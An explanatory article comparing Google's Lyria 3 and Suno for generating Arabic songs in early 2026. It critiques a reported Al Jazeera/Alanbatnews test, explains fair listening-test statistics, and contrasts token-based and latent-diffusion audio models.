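# Lyria 3 and Suno in Al Jazeera's Arabic song tests

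## Lyria 3 and Suno in February 2026

Lyria 3 and Suno are models that turn a written description into a finished song, with instruments and usually a singing voice. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, developed Lyria 3, and Google released it to the public on 18 February 2026 as a feature of its chatbot app, Gemini. Suno is both a company and its service. The company raised $250 million in November 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google launches Lyria 3 music generation model* (2026).

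Lyria 3 launched with eight languages, none of them Arabic. Google announced an Arabic beta the next day for Ramadan. That month Al Jazeera Net, the Qatari broadcaster's Arabic-language news site, reportedly tried both products on Arabic songs and preferred Suno for its singing and Lyria for its clean sound. Lyria made 30-second clips in the Gemini app, while Suno made whole songs of up to eight minutes, so their outputs were not quite comparable.

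### One Arabic request, from prompt to clip

A prompt is the description a user types. Google's *Ramadan greetings, now customized using Lyria 3 & Nano Banana* (2026) gives "an upbeat, modern Arabic fusion track for Ramadan" as an example for Arabic music. According to Google's *Create custom soundtracks with Lyria 3 in the Gemini app* (2026), a signed-in adult can try it by opening the tools menu in Gemini, picking "Create music" and typing the prompt.

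That sentence specifies a mood, a style and an occasion, and leaves the rest to the software. Gemini writes the lyrics by default. *A new way to express yourself* (Yawili and Hamed Torres, 2026), Google's announcement of the feature, lists automatic lyrics first among the improvements over earlier Lyria models. The request doesn't name any instruments, so the model picks some that suit the genre. It also leaves the language of the singing open, since "Arabic fusion" is a kind of music. A user who wants Arabic lyrics would do better to ask for them, and SiliconANGLE's report includes the language of the lyrics among the details that a prompt can specify.

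Seconds later, Gemini returns a 30-second track and a cover picture made by Nano Banana, Google's image generator. The user can share a link to the track or download it as an MP3 (audio only) or an MP4 (a video showing the cover).

The final output is a waveform, the sequence of air-pressure values that makes up a digital recording. Lyria 3 produces stereo sound at a sample rate of 44.1 kHz, or 44,100 values a second per channel, according to a later Google page for developers, *إنشاء الموسيقى باستخدام Lyria 3* ("Generating music with Lyria 3"). A 30-second clip therefore contains 1,323,000 values per channel, or more than 2.6 million in all.

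Al Jazeera's reported explanation of why Lyria 3 and Suno sound different depends on two more terms used to describe how models generate audio. An audio token is one entry from a fixed list of codes and represents part of a short slice of sound. A latent is a compressed numerical description of sound that uses continuous values instead of entries from a list. Lyria 3 works on latents, according to Google DeepMind's *Lyria 3* (2026), its model card (a short technical summary published with a model).

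The prompt can also be a photograph or a video. The model card lists only text as an input, but The Batch's *Gemini's Music Generator* reports that the Gemini app first converts the picture or video into text and passes the text to Lyria. Someone who uploads a photograph of a table set for iftar, the evening meal that breaks the Ramadan fast, is in effect sending Lyria a few lines of description written by Gemini.

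### Lyria 3 as Google launched it

Google launched the feature as a beta for users aged 18 and over, in English, German, Spanish, French, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Portuguese. It came first to desktop computers, with the mobile app to follow over several days.

Google's Middle East and North Africa team announced the Arabic version of Lyria 3 on 19 February 2026, and Nawar (2026), in *You Can Now Create Arabic Music with Google's Lyria 3*, reported it for readers in Egypt the same day. Arab News' *Google launches AI music model in English, Arabic* (2026), dated 18 February, already lists Arabic among the languages (and leaves out German), but neither of Google's own posts of that day mentions Arabic. Arab News used the same Ramadan prompt as the regional announcement, so the paper most likely had Google's regional press material early.

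The announcement is mostly the global launch post with local examples. A mother's home-cooked plantains became rice and beans, and a dog called Duncan became a cat called Katkoot. Google presented the Arabic version that month as an unfinished beta, and did not say which Arabic dialects it could sing, how it handled Arabic spelling or whether it could play Arab scales. In the launch post, the company had said only that it planned to "expand quality and coverage of more languages".

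Google said in both posts that the goal was to give people a way to express themselves, not to create a musical masterpiece. Its suggested uses included jokes, greetings and songs about pets, which suit the 30-second limit. Subscribers to Google's paid AI plans got "higher limits", which seem to have meant more tracks, as nothing in the launch posts suggests longer ones. *Google Integrates Lyria 3 Into Gemini for 30-Second AI Music*, a page on the aggregator Particle, puts the daily allowance at 10 tracks for free users and at 20, 50 or 100 for the three paid plans. Google's posts give no numbers, so Particle's figures are best read as approximate.

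Within the half-minute a user had a fair amount of say, all of it through the prompt. The fullest account from that month is McHugh-Johnson (2026), in *6 tips for prompting Lyria 3 in the Gemini app*, which Google published on 23 February. A user could ask for:

- a genre and a period, or a blend of genres
- particular instruments on top of the ones that the genre would bring with it
- a male or female singer, a baritone or a soprano, a whole choir, or a voice with a given quality such as gravelly or breathy
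- a change over the course of the track, for example a quiet piano that builds into a loud chorus

To use their own lyrics, users typed "Lyrics:" followed by the lines. This was how an Arabic user could put a particular verse or a family name into the song instead of accepting Gemini's lyrics. Words in parentheses became backing vocals, so "Let's go (go)" produced an echo. McHugh-Johnson advised keeping the text short because the song lasted only 30 seconds.

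Users could name a real artist in a prompt, but Google did not intend the app to imitate that artist. The app used the name as "broad creative inspiration" and produced a track with a similar style or mood. Google also ran filters that compared the output with existing content. Yawili and Hamed Torres conceded that this approach might not be foolproof and invited people to report tracks that infringed their rights. A request for a song in the manner of the Egyptian singer Umm Kulthum should therefore have produced a track with some of the atmosphere of her recordings but not her voice. A listener who marked the track down for not sounding like her would have been penalizing it for a restriction Google had imposed deliberately.

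Every track from the Gemini app also carries SynthID, an inaudible watermark that lets Google's tools recognise audio from its own models. Anyone can upload a file to Gemini and ask whether Google AI made it. Gemini checks the file for SynthID and then, according to Google, also uses "its own reasoning" before it replies.

### Suno in the same month

Several Suno models were in use in February 2026, so "Suno" could mean more than one of them. Suno released v5 on 23 September 2025 (*Introducing v5*, 2025) and its next main version, v5.5, on 26 March 2026 (*Introducing v5.5*, 2026). The current model in February was therefore v5, which only subscribers to the two paid plans, Pro and Premier, could use.

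Free users had a different model, v4.5-all. TechRadar's *Suno just replaced its free AI music model with v4.5-all* describes it as a slightly less powerful variant of v4.5 that could still make a full-length song with lyrics and vocals. TechRadar also described v5 as still to come, which cannot be right, because Suno's running list of releases, *What's New*, places v4.5-all after v5 and some way before v5.5. That order means v4.5-all was on the free plan by February.

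The same Ramadan sentence works in Suno. The user types it unchanged in Simple mode, and Suno returns two versions, each a song rather than a clip, as Suno's *Create Music with Text* explains. Suno's *Introducing v4.5* announced the eight-minute limit, and its help article *Introducing v5* gives v5's range as 30 seconds to 8 minutes. The v5 article's promise of "flawless structural coherence" is advertising, but the article also says, more usefully, that v5 lays out verses, choruses, bridges and endings without instructions from the user.

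Suno users could not choose a song's length in advance. According to *Suno Guide*, an independent manual, the model determined it until July 2026, when Suno added a length slider to its website.

Custom Mode gave more control. It replaces the single box with separate fields for style, lyrics and title. A user could write "upbeat modern Arabic fusion, oud and hand drums, female singer" in the first (the oud is the Arab lute) and paste an Arabic text into the second, or press a button to have lyrics written. Users keep the rights to any original words that they enter, on free and paid plans alike, according to Suno's *Can I use my own lyrics?*

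Users also shaped the song by typing section tags in square brackets in the lyrics field. [Verse] above four lines marks them as a verse, [Chorus] marks the refrain, and tags such as [Interlude] and [End] mark parts without words. *Prompting Suno with Song Structure Tags for Better Composition*, another independent guide, warns that the model may follow its own pattern instead of the tags. It calls the [Intro] tag "notoriously unreliable" and suggests [Short Instrumental Intro] instead. Whittaker (2026), in *Custom Lyrics in Suno v5*, a guide updated that January, compares lyrics to sheet music for the singing voice and recommends consistent syllable counts so that the model does not rush a line or cut it off.

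If a song ended too soon or ended badly, the user could continue it with Extend. The steps are in Suno's *How do I make my song longer?* The user opens the menu beside a finished song, chooses Extend, writes the next lyrics and, if need be, picks the exact moment from which the new part should start. Suno generates the continuation as "Part 2". Once the user is happy with it, a command called Get Whole Song joins the two parts into a single track. (The article speaks of going beyond four minutes, a limit that v4.5 had already doubled.)

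Subscribers could repair a song as well as lengthen it. Suno's *Making Music*, a help index from the months when v5 was the latest model, describes Crop, which trims the beginning or end, and Replace Section, which regenerates one passage and keeps the rest. Both required a paid plan. If v5 mispronounced an Arabic line, a subscriber could try that line again and keep the rest of the song.

Suno measures usage in credits. According to Suno's *What type of plan do I have?*, the free plan gave 50 credits a day, enough for ten songs, or presumably five requests, since each request produces two songs. Pro gave 2,500 credits a month and Premier 10,000, enough for 500 and 2,000 songs at the same rate. A June 2026 version of Suno's *Start making music for free* lists Pro at $8 a month and Premier at $24 with yearly billing, and excludes commercial use of songs made on the free plan.

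**The two products in February 2026**

| | Lyria 3 in the Gemini app | Suno |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Lyria 3, in beta; Arabic beta from 19 February | v5 for subscribers, v4.5-all for free users |
| Length of a track | 30 seconds | Up to 8 minutes with v5, more with Extend |
| Lyrics | Automatic, or the user's own after "Lyrics:" | Automatic, or the user's own in Custom Mode |
| Control over sections | A description in the prompt | Section tags in the lyrics, which the model may ignore |
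| Changes to a finished track | No editing tools like Suno's | Extend; Crop and Replace Section for subscribers |
| Free use | About 10 tracks a day, according to Particle | 50 credits a day, enough for 10 songs |
| What payment added | Higher limits | The v5 model, more credits and more editing tools |

An eight-minute Suno song is sixteen times as long as a 30-second Lyria clip. This difference matters most when judging song structure. At 120 beats a minute, with four beats to the bar, 30 seconds hold 15 bars, and a single verse of ordinary pop often takes 16. Lyria could fit in a short verse and a refrain if the lines were brief, but not a second verse that develops the first or a long instrumental introduction. If a reviewer finds full song structure in Suno's output but not in Lyria's, part of the difference comes from a limit Google set for the Gemini app, so it is poor evidence of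 what the underlying model could do.

Singing and sound quality are easier to compare, since half a minute is enough to hear whether a voice is expressive or a recording is clean. The choice of Suno model matters more for these comparisons. A tester who paid for neither product would have heard Google's newest music model but only Suno's v4.5-all, which was weaker than the v5 that subscribers had.

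## What Al Jazeera reported and how far the test can be trusted

### Where the verdicts come from

Nine searches in Arabic and English did not find the original comparison on aljazeera.net. *Suno AI vs. Lyria 3*, an English article on the Jordanian news site Alanbatnews, covers the same subject and reaches the same conclusions but does not mention Al Jazeera. It is probably a translation or rewrite of the Al Jazeera piece, but because this is an inference, the verdicts are best attributed to Alanbatnews.

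The article has no date or byline. The page shows an unfilled placeholder for a title under the headline, so software probably assembled the page and nobody checked the result. The wording suggests that the article was translated from Arabic, because it calls Arab scales "Eastern scales", a literal translation of the common Arabic term.

The article most likely dates from late February or March 2026, judging by its contents, which fits the month reported for Al Jazeera's comparison. It can't be older than Lyria 3's release on 18 February, and it describes Lyria APIs (interfaces that let other software use a model) for generating complete songs as still to come. In March, Google announced Lyria 3 Pro, which makes songs of up to three minutes, as 9to5Google's *Gemini app now lets you create 3-minute songs with Lyria 3 Pro* reported, and Google's *Build with Lyria 3, our newest music generation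 model* announced API access to that model for developers. A writer who knew this probably wouldn't have described such APIs as a future development.

The bigger problem is that the article identifies no lyrics, prompts or songs. It also omits how many tracks anyone generated, which Suno model made them, who listened and how they scored the tracks. It never mentions that anyone listened at all. The original may have included these details and lost them in the rewriting. Or there may have been no test in the usual sense, and the writer may have collected what was generally known about the two products. The article's advice on Lyria makes this second possibility more likely, because it describes a feature that the Gemini app did not have.

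### The verdicts one by one

Alanbatnews first credits Suno with structure, saying that it distinguishes verses from choruses and bridges and so produces long, coherent pieces. The article attributes this to Suno predicting audio tokens much as a language model predicts words. The length follows from the two products' limits and doesn't need a listening test to confirm it. But a six-minute song can still lack coherence, and the article gives no example of a coherent one.

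Alanbatnews also credits Suno with mimicking the spirit, performance and vocal expression of Arabic songs, particularly in popular genres. It attributes this to "a large database of contemporary Arabic songs" but gives no source for the database. The verdict is plausible, including the emphasis on popular genres, because a model trained on recordings tends to do best in the styles that people record most. But it is a judgement of taste, and the article doesn't identify who made it.

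Alanbatnews reports occasional digital noise in Suno's songs, in which the frequencies of the instruments blend with those of the voice and make the parts hard to separate later. This matters to anyone who wants to keep the vocals and replace the instruments. Producers call the separated parts stems, and Suno's song editor has a button for extracting them, according to Suno's *How to Use*. This verdict would be the easiest to check, by exporting the stems of ten Arabic songs and listening for the oud in the vocal tracks, but the article doesn't mention such a check.

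Lyria is praised mainly for its clarity. Alanbatnews describes its sound as comparable to a studio recording and cites the sample rate, "44.1 kHz or higher", and the bit depth, the number of bits used to store each value of the waveform. These figures don't support that judgment. Ordinary CDs use a sample rate of 44.1 kHz, and a noisy performance stored at that rate is still noisy. Bit depth describes uncompressed files, but Gemini gave its users MP3s, which are compressed and have no fixed bit depth.

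The evaluation that Google DeepMind published with Lyria 3 gives better evidence of the model's clarity. It used human and automated tests to compare Lyria 3 with several music models, including Lyria 2, on musical quality, vocal quality, audio fidelity and adherence to the prompt. The company reported a significant improvement over Lyria 2 in audio fidelity and better adherence to prompts in songs with lyrics, but did not report a gain in vocal quality. These results loosely fit a verdict of clean sound and unremarkable singing. However, Google DeepMind gave no scores, did not name Suno among the models compared, and may have left out the vocal results for reasons other than a lack of improvement.

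Alanbatnews also counts SynthID in Lyria's favour and says it protects rights, making Lyria "a safer option for professionals". But the watermark doesn't settle who owns a track or whether its melody is too close to somebody else's song, the risk a professional would worry about most.

The praise for Arab instruments is more specific. Alanbatnews writes that Lyria "accurately simulates string resonance" when asked for a piece for oud or qanun (a plucked zither), and is therefore suitable for instrumental pieces and soundtracks. But a clip could reproduce the sound of the strings accurately and still miss the pitches an Arab scale needs.

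Alanbatnews finds that both models imitate well and produce coherent melodies, but miss "the essence of improvisation" because they rely on statistical patterns. This claim cannot be tested as worded because the article does not define that essence. Researchers could test a narrower claim by playing experienced oud players a mixture of generated and recorded taqasim, which are solo improvisations that explore a mode, and asking which were which. If the players did no better than guessing, the models' reliance on statistical patterns would be a poor argument against their improvisations.

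The article judges Suno on voices and structure, but Lyria on clarity and strings. It doesn't describe how well Lyria sings in Arabic or how Suno's oud sounds. It recommends Suno for singing, but doesn't report that Lyria sang the same lines less well.

Al Jazeera ends by recommending Suno for reaching an audience and for emotion, and Lyria for professional work and "sonic creativity". The Lyria recommendation was odd for February 2026, when a professional using the Gemini app would have received 30-second MP3s.

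### Checking the tips against the products

The tips for Suno hold up well. Alanbatnews recommends using Custom Mode, with section tags such as [Verse 1], [Chorus] and [Bridge] in the lyrics and a detailed description of the style. Its sample description is "acoustic Arabic pop, oud, emotional, slow rhythm, female vocals, high quality". It advises users to leave out the names of famous artists and instead describe the voice as rough, soft, ethereal or powerful. If a song begins well but ends too soon, the site suggests continuing it with Extend and merging the parts into one file.

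All of these functions existed in Suno. Jack Righteous' *Extend Your Suno Songs with New Verses or Outros*, an independent guide, adds that an [Outro] or [End] tag in the lyrics field helps an extension end properly. Only the [Intro] tag, which Alanbatnews recommends along with the others, is unreliable. Suno's editor can also insert a new section between two existing ones. The user sets the number of beats, writes lyrics to fit, listens to two versions and keeps one.

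Al Jazeera advises Lyria users to begin with a 30-second introduction of taqasim and "then use the Add Section feature to gradually introduce the lyrics". Gemini had no such feature that month. A 30-second introduction would have filled the entire track and left no room for lyrics, and neither the global launch post nor Google's Arabic announcement describes any way to continue a track. On launch day, SiliconANGLE listed longer tracks and Suno-like editing among the features Google could add later. Even for a later model, Google's *Generate music with Lyria 3.5* tells developers that each request stands alone and that they cannot refine a clip through further prompts.

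"Add Section" is the label of an option in Udio, a rival song generator. In Udio's *Extend Your Song*, the user picks a song, clicks "Extend" and chooses between "Add Intro", "Add Section" and "Add Outro", for up to ten sections in total. The 30 seconds also fit Udio, which adds at most 32 seconds of audio at a time, according to Apiframe, a company that sells access to it. Starting with a half-minute introduction and then adding sections with lyrics is a sensible way to use Udio, so the writer most likely confused the two products.

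Google did have two other tools that came closer to the description:

- ProducerAI, a service for creating and refining songs, joined Google's experimental arm, Google Labs, on 24 February 2026. It used a preview version of Lyria 3 and was available worldwide on free and paid plans, as Roman (2026), in *ProducerAI*, announced. Someone who tested Lyria there in the last days of February could have reworked a song step by step, but Roman does not mention a feature called "Add Section".
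- Google AI Studio, a website for developers, gained a "Composer mode" in which the user builds a song section by section. It arrived together with the API for full songs, which Alanbatnews still placed in the future.

Neither is the Gemini app, where most people would have looked for Lyria 3. If the writer did use ProducerAI, the article should have named it so that readers could reproduce the result. If the writer took the tip from Udio, that is a reason to doubt the other statements about Lyria, including the praise for its oud.

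### What a side-by-side test can establish

The article may be based on a real test, in which a journalist typed similar requests into both products, listened and wrote down impressions. Newspapers often test software this way. Il Sole 24 Ore, the Italian business daily, tested Lyria 3 and described its 30 seconds as "crumbs" compared with what Suno and Udio offered.

In an informal test, a single clip is enough to show that a model can produce a believable oud or that it can get Arabic wrong. A handful of clips is much weaker evidence that one model is better than the other, because that depends on what each model usually produces. How the tester handles the clips before anyone listens can also decide the result.

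Cutting the Suno song to 30 seconds would make the clips equal in length, but someone would have to choose which 30 seconds. The opening may contain no singing, and the chorus shows Suno at its best, after a build-up that Lyria had no time for. One workable rule, fixed in advance, would be to play 20 seconds of each track, starting from the first sung word. This would be fair to the voices but would not test structure, which could not be compared fairly until Google offered longer songs.

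Song generators give a different result each time, and Google warns developers that the same prompt can produce different music. If a tester compares the better of Suno's two versions with Gemini's only clip, Suno has had an extra try.

If the two models were equally good, each of the three clips would be equally likely to be the best. Two of them are Suno's, so this advantage alone would make Suno win two times out of three, or 67% of the time. With five tries against one, the figure rises to five in six, about 83%. The calculation assumes that the tester can reliably pick out the best clip, and a tester with a poorer ear would produce a smaller bias. The remedy is to decide beforehand to use the first result from each product, or the same number from each, and to publish how many there were.

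If each product writes its own lyrics, a listener may prefer one song because its verse is funnier, and the tester will record this as a preference for the voice. Both products should sing the same lyrics, short enough for Lyria's half-minute songs and spelled the same way, since written Arabic usually omits the short vowels that a singer needs. The instructions around the lyrics should also match and be in Arabic. According to Google's documentation, Lyria 3.5 writes lyrics in the language of the prompt. If the February version did the same, an English request for an Arabic song could have caused a mistake unrelated to Lyria's singing.

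Listeners should not know which product made which clip. Someone who has read that Suno is good at emotion will tend to hear emotion in the track labelled Suno. The tester should remove file names and cover pictures, shuffle the order and match the clips' loudness, because people tend to prefer the louder recording. The SynthID watermark is inaudible, so it will not reveal which clip is which. Artificial Analysis' *Music Arena Leaderboard*, a public voting site, uses a similar format in which visitors hear two clips and must listen for a minimum time before they can choose.

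Any attentive listener can judge whether a song sounds clean, but judging its pronunciation takes someone who speaks its dialect. Cairenes, for example, pronounce the letter *jim* as a hard *g*, which is correct in an Egyptian pop song but would sound wrong in a Lebanese one. Because the Arabic beta has no official list of dialects, a tester would have to try several, with different judges for each. The judges should also answer separate questions about the voice, the sound and the instruments, as in Google DeepMind's evaluation. An overall preference alone wouldn't show whether a song won because of its singer or its clean recording.

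### Why seven out of ten is not enough

A test that meets all these conditions can still be too small. Suppose listeners hear ten pairs of clips, one from each model, and prefer Suno in seven. Even if they had no real preference, so that each choice was like a coin toss, Suno would win seven or more pairs about 17% of the time. Ten tosses have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely outcomes. Suno wins exactly seven pairs in 120 of them, eight in 45, nine in 10 and all ten in 1, which makes 176 outcomes out of 1,024.

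Roughly one test in six would favour Suno at least this strongly by luck alone. If the tester had no favourite beforehand, seven wins for Lyria would have been just as notable, so the chance of a result this lopsided in either direction is 34%.

More pairs help a great deal, even if the share of wins stays the same:

| Pairs won by one named model | Chance of doing at least this well by luck |
|---|---|
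| 6 of 10 | 38% |
| 7 of 10 | 17% |
| 8 of 10 | 5.5% |
| 9 of 10 | 1.1% |
| 14 of 20 | 5.8% |
| 35 of 50 | 0.3% |
| 70 of 100 | 0.004% |

Suno's seven wins out of ten don't show that the models are equal, either. By the usual 95% standard, the result is compatible with listeners truly preferring Suno between about 35% and 93% of the time. Small tests also often miss real differences. If listeners truly preferred Suno 70% of the time, and the tester sensibly required at least nine wins out of ten to name a winner, the tester would name Suno the winner only about 15% of the time.

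These numbers also require the pairs to be independent. If ten people all hear the same two clips, their opinions apply only to those clips. Even if all ten agree, they could prefer the other model in the next pair. The tester needs many different songs, preferably in several styles, to support a claim about the models.

Research on music generators uses much larger tests. In *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies*, Grötschla, Solak and colleagues (2025) generated about 6,000 songs with 12 models and had some 2,500 people make 15,000 comparisons between pairs of clips. Twelve models form 66 pairs, so an even spread would give each pair of models about 227 comparisons. With that many, a 70% preference would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. The study tested how well automatic quality scores agree with human taste, so it can't settle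 which model sings Arabic better, but it does show how much listening a reliable ranking takes.

A newsroom choosing between two products would need only a hundred pairs of songs to detect a difference as large as 70 to 30, far fewer than 15,000. Generating them was already cheap in February 2026. One month of Suno's Pro plan covered about 250 requests to v5, and a free Gemini account, at the reported ten tracks a day, would have produced a hundred Lyria clips in ten days. Most of the effort would have gone into writing the lyrics and finding willing listeners from Cairo, Beirut and the Gulf.

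## Audio tokens against waveform modelling

Alanbatnews attributes Suno's ability to structure songs to token prediction, and Lyria's clean sound to signal processing and neural networks used "to directly manipulate waveforms". The description of Suno matches what the company's chief executive has said about its models up to early 2026. But Google says in its documentation that Lyria also works on compressed sound, which contradicts the description of Lyria 3. The two designs do differ, but the difference explains less than Alanbatnews assumes.

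### Why a generator compresses sound first

A 30-second Lyria clip contains 2.6 million values, about as many as the words in 26 novels of 100,000 words each. An eight-minute song at the same sample rate contains more than 42 million. A model working on the waveform would also have to handle patterns at very different scales. One cycle of the A that orchestras tune to takes about 100 values per channel, while a chorus that returns after a minute is 2.6 million values per channel away.

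Some systems do work at this level. *DEMON* (2026), a paper on a diffusion system for live music, gives DDSP and RAVE as examples, both small and fast enough to synthesize sound in real time. DDSP stands for "differentiable digital signal processing", and its lead author, Jesse Engel, later contributed to Google's real-time Lyria model. The wording in Alanbatnews fits DDSP rather well, so the writer may have read a description of this older work and applied it to Lyria 3.

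Large song generators usually rely on a codec, which consists of two neural networks. The encoder compresses audio into a short code, and the decoder rebuilds audio from it. *Live Music Models* (Lyria Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) gives exact figures for one codec, SpectroStream. The paper is about models that play continuously while a user steers them.

SpectroStream divides 48 kHz stereo audio, which has 96,000 values a second, into 25 frames a second. Each frame covers 40 milliseconds and 3,840 values. The encoder describes each frame with up to 64 tokens, each chosen from a list of 1,024 entries. The first token gives a rough version of the frame, and each later token describes the error that remains. This is like giving a length in metres, then adding the centimetres and then the millimetres. Engineers call the method residual vector quantization.

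Magenta RealTime, the openly released model in the paper, generates only the first 16 tokens of each frame. For half a minute of music, the savings are large:

| Form of 30 seconds of 48 kHz stereo | Items to generate | Data rate |
|---|---|---|
| Waveform, at 16 bits per value | 2,880,000 values | 1,536 kilobits a second |
| All 64 tokens per frame | 48,000 tokens | 16 kilobits a second |
| First 16 tokens per frame | 12,000 tokens | 4 kilobits a second |

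The shortest version has 240 times fewer items than the waveform. A plain transformer, the type of network behind language models, compares every position in a sequence with the others, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. The codec would therefore cut that number by a factor of almost 58,000.

Compression also limits sound quality. The decoder can rebuild only what the tokens describe, so even a generator that chose every token perfectly would sound no better than the decoder allows. Developers therefore put much effort into the codec. Google's researchers trained the SpectroStream codec partly by comparing rebuilt sound with the original and partly with a second network that learned to tell the two apart.

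### Token prediction step by step

Magenta RealTime is a convenient example because Google published its code and weights. A token model of this kind goes through four steps.

1. **Encoding.** The developers run recordings through the codec and obtain sequences of tokens. For Magenta RealTime they used about 190,000 hours of mostly instrumental stock music, and each training example was a 12-second excerpt.
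2. **Training.** The model receives the earlier tokens and a description of the style, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model so that the token that really came next becomes more probable.
3. **Generation.** The model receives a user's description, draws a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process.
4. **Decoding.** The codec's decoder turns the finished tokens into a waveform.

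If *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the tokens of a piece and *c* is the description, the model breaks the probability of the whole piece into a chain of small predictions:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid c)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1},c)$$

Language models use the same formula for words, and the method is called autoregression. The music production magazine Sound On Sound compares it to predictive text on a phone. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. The penalty is 3.0 if that probability was 5%, and 0.7 if it was 50%.

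Magenta RealTime draws each token at random from the 40 most probable entries instead of always taking the most probable one. A setting raises the chances of the less likely entries above their raw probabilities. This is one reason the same request can produce different music each time.

Magenta RealTime generates music in two-second chunks. For each chunk, its input is the first four tokens of every frame from the previous ten seconds, 1,000 tokens in total, plus 12 tokens that describe the style. It then generates 800 new tokens, 16 for each of the chunk's 50 frames. Using only four tokens per frame for the earlier music saves time, and the developers judged that this coarse version is enough to continue from.

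A token model cannot revise a token once it has generated it, which *DEMON* lists among the practical limits of Google's real-time design. If a sung phrase starts badly, the model has to continue from the bad start.

### What Suno has disclosed

Suno openly released one model of this type, a text-to-audio model called Bark. The notes published with it, *Bark* (2023), describe an architecture like that of GPT, OpenAI's family of language models. Bark was mainly for speech, but it could also laugh and sigh, and it could sing if the user put musical note symbols around the words. It worked best for passages of about 13 seconds. Its 13 supported languages did not include Arabic.

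Bark generates sound in stages, according to *Bark*, a page from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One transformer converts the text into "semantic" tokens that capture its meaning. A second uses those tokens to predict the two coarsest layers of tokens for EnCodec, a codec from Meta. A third network fills in the finer layers. It can use context from both earlier and later in the clip, so even Bark does not generate everything strictly from left to right.

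The Bark notes refer readers interested in music to Suno's separate text-to-music models. Bark therefore shows where Suno started, but not what subscribers were using in February 2026. The best evidence for that comes from interviews with Mikey Shulman, Suno's co-founder and chief executive.

In Latent Space's 2024 interview *Making Transformers Sing*, Shulman called Suno's model a language model whose tokens correspond to audio. It predicts "the next tiny little bit of audio" and repeats this for as long as the user wants. Other networks first encode the audio in "discrete representations", using a method he described as at least similar to open-source codecs. He would not go into more detail because the choice of tokens was a large part of the company's "secret sauce".

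Shulman gave the same account of the design in 2026, in Sequoia Capital's *Suno’s Mikey Shulman*, a podcast interview recorded when v5.5 was the latest model. He said Suno had chosen "autoregression instead of diffusion", accepting poorer sound to get full songs. He was recalling an early decision, not documenting v5, but nothing in the interview suggests that Suno had since reversed it. Alanbatnews's claim is therefore fairly well supported.

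In the same interview, Shulman described Suno much as Alanbatnews described Lyria, saying that it treats music as "just a sound wave", sampled 48,000 times a second. Shulman meant that Suno's models learn about notes and instruments from recordings instead of having them built in. This doesn't mean that the models work on raw sample values, and Shulman credited the company's early breakthrough to compressing audio very efficiently.

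Suno has not published its codec, the number of tokens per second, or its models' context length. Shulman described the models as "pretty small" but gave no size. Even less is public about v6, which replaced them. According to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026), Suno built v6 "from the ground up" and trained it on licensed Warner music and data from its own users. Suno's *Introducing v6* (2026) lists features but does not describe the architecture. The token explanation may still hold for v6, but nobody outside Suno can confirm it.

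### Latent diffusion step by step

A latent diffusion model also starts with an encoder that compresses recordings into latents. The latents are continuous, so the encoder does not have to round each frame to entries from a list. The model then learns to remove noise from the latents.

For each training example, the developers take the latents of a real recording and mix them with random noise. Sometimes they add a little noise, and sometimes so much that almost nothing of the music remains. The network receives the noisy latents, the noise level and a caption such as "slow Arabic pop with oud". Its task is to estimate the noise. In the standard version of the method, training minimizes

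$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\,\varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta(\alpha_t z+\sigma_t\varepsilon,\;t,\;c)\,\big\|^2$$

Here *z* is the clean latents, *ε* the noise, *t* the noise level and *c* the caption. The numbers *α* and *σ* set the proportions of music and noise at that level, and *ε* with the subscript *θ* is the network's estimate of the noise. The formula is the squared difference between the real noise and the estimate, averaged over many recordings and noise levels.

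Suppose one value in a clean latent is 0.80, the noise is −0.50, and they are mixed in proportions of 0.6 and 0.8. The network receives 0.6 × 0.80 − 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.08. If it estimates the noise as −0.50, subtracting the scaled noise and dividing by 0.6 gives back 0.80. If it estimates −0.40, the penalty is 0.01 and the recovered value is about 0.67, so the rebuilt sound will be slightly off. A real clip has many thousands of such values, and the network can use all of them, along with the caption, to estimate the noise.

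To generate a clip, the model starts from pure noise. The network estimates the noise, removes part of it and repeats this, usually tens of times. Broad features tend to appear early and details later. Once the latents are clean, the decoder converts them into a waveform.

Such a model usually works on the whole passage in every round, so the end of a clip can influence its beginning, and the next round can improve a weak phrase. However, the length of the passage normally has to be set before the model starts. This would fit the 30-second clips in Gemini, although Google has not given a technical reason for that length.

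### What Google has disclosed about Lyria

Google DeepMind's model card for Lyria 3 describes the architecture in one sentence, as "latent diffusion, applied to temporal audio latents". "Temporal" presumably means that the latents follow the order of the music, as a codec's frames do. The card dates from launch day, and Google updated it in March 2026. According to its introduction, it covers "Lyria 3 and subsequent versions".

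Google also published a card for Lyria 3.5, the next main version. Küstür (2026) reported on the Turkish technology site Teknoblog that the card describes latent diffusion over temporal representations of audio. The wording is almost identical to that of the Lyria 3 card, so Google seems to have kept the basic design.

The Lyria 3 card therefore shows that the model does not manipulate the waveform directly. The waveform exists only after decoding, and the same is true of Suno. Google has not disclosed the codec, the number of latents per second, or the model's size. It has not confirmed the exact training formula either, and developers use several similar versions of the one above.

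The article does not mention that some of Google's music models predict tokens instead of using diffusion. One is Lyria RealTime, which Google offers to developers for live music. According to *Live Music Models*, it has the same general architecture as Magenta RealTime, with more controls and a small extra network. This network adds 48 fine tokens to the 16 in each frame, so the decoder receives 64.

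Google and Suno have disclosed the following designs:

| Model | Compressed form | How it generates | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bark | Tokens | In sequence, with the finest layers filled in afterwards | Suno's open release |
| Suno up to v5.5 | Tokens | In sequence | Shulman's interviews |
| Suno v6 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Suno's announcement |
| Lyria 3 and 3.5 | Latents | By removing noise in repeated rounds | Google DeepMind's card, and Küstür for 3.5 |
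| Lyria RealTime | Tokens | In sequence, two seconds at a time | *Live Music Models* |

Developers can also combine these methods. The system in *Generative Audio Language Modeling with Continuous-Valued Tokens and Masked Next-Token Prediction* predicts audio piece by piece, like a language model, but each piece is continuous and comes from a small diffusion process. On a set of captioned everyday sounds, it beat AudioGen, an earlier model with ordinary tokens, by 20% on one standard measure and 40% on another. The test didn't use songs, so it is weak evidence about singing, but it does show that the choice between tokens and latents is separate from the choice to generate in sequence. Nothing Suno has published about v6 rules out such a hybrid.

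### Does token prediction explain long songs?

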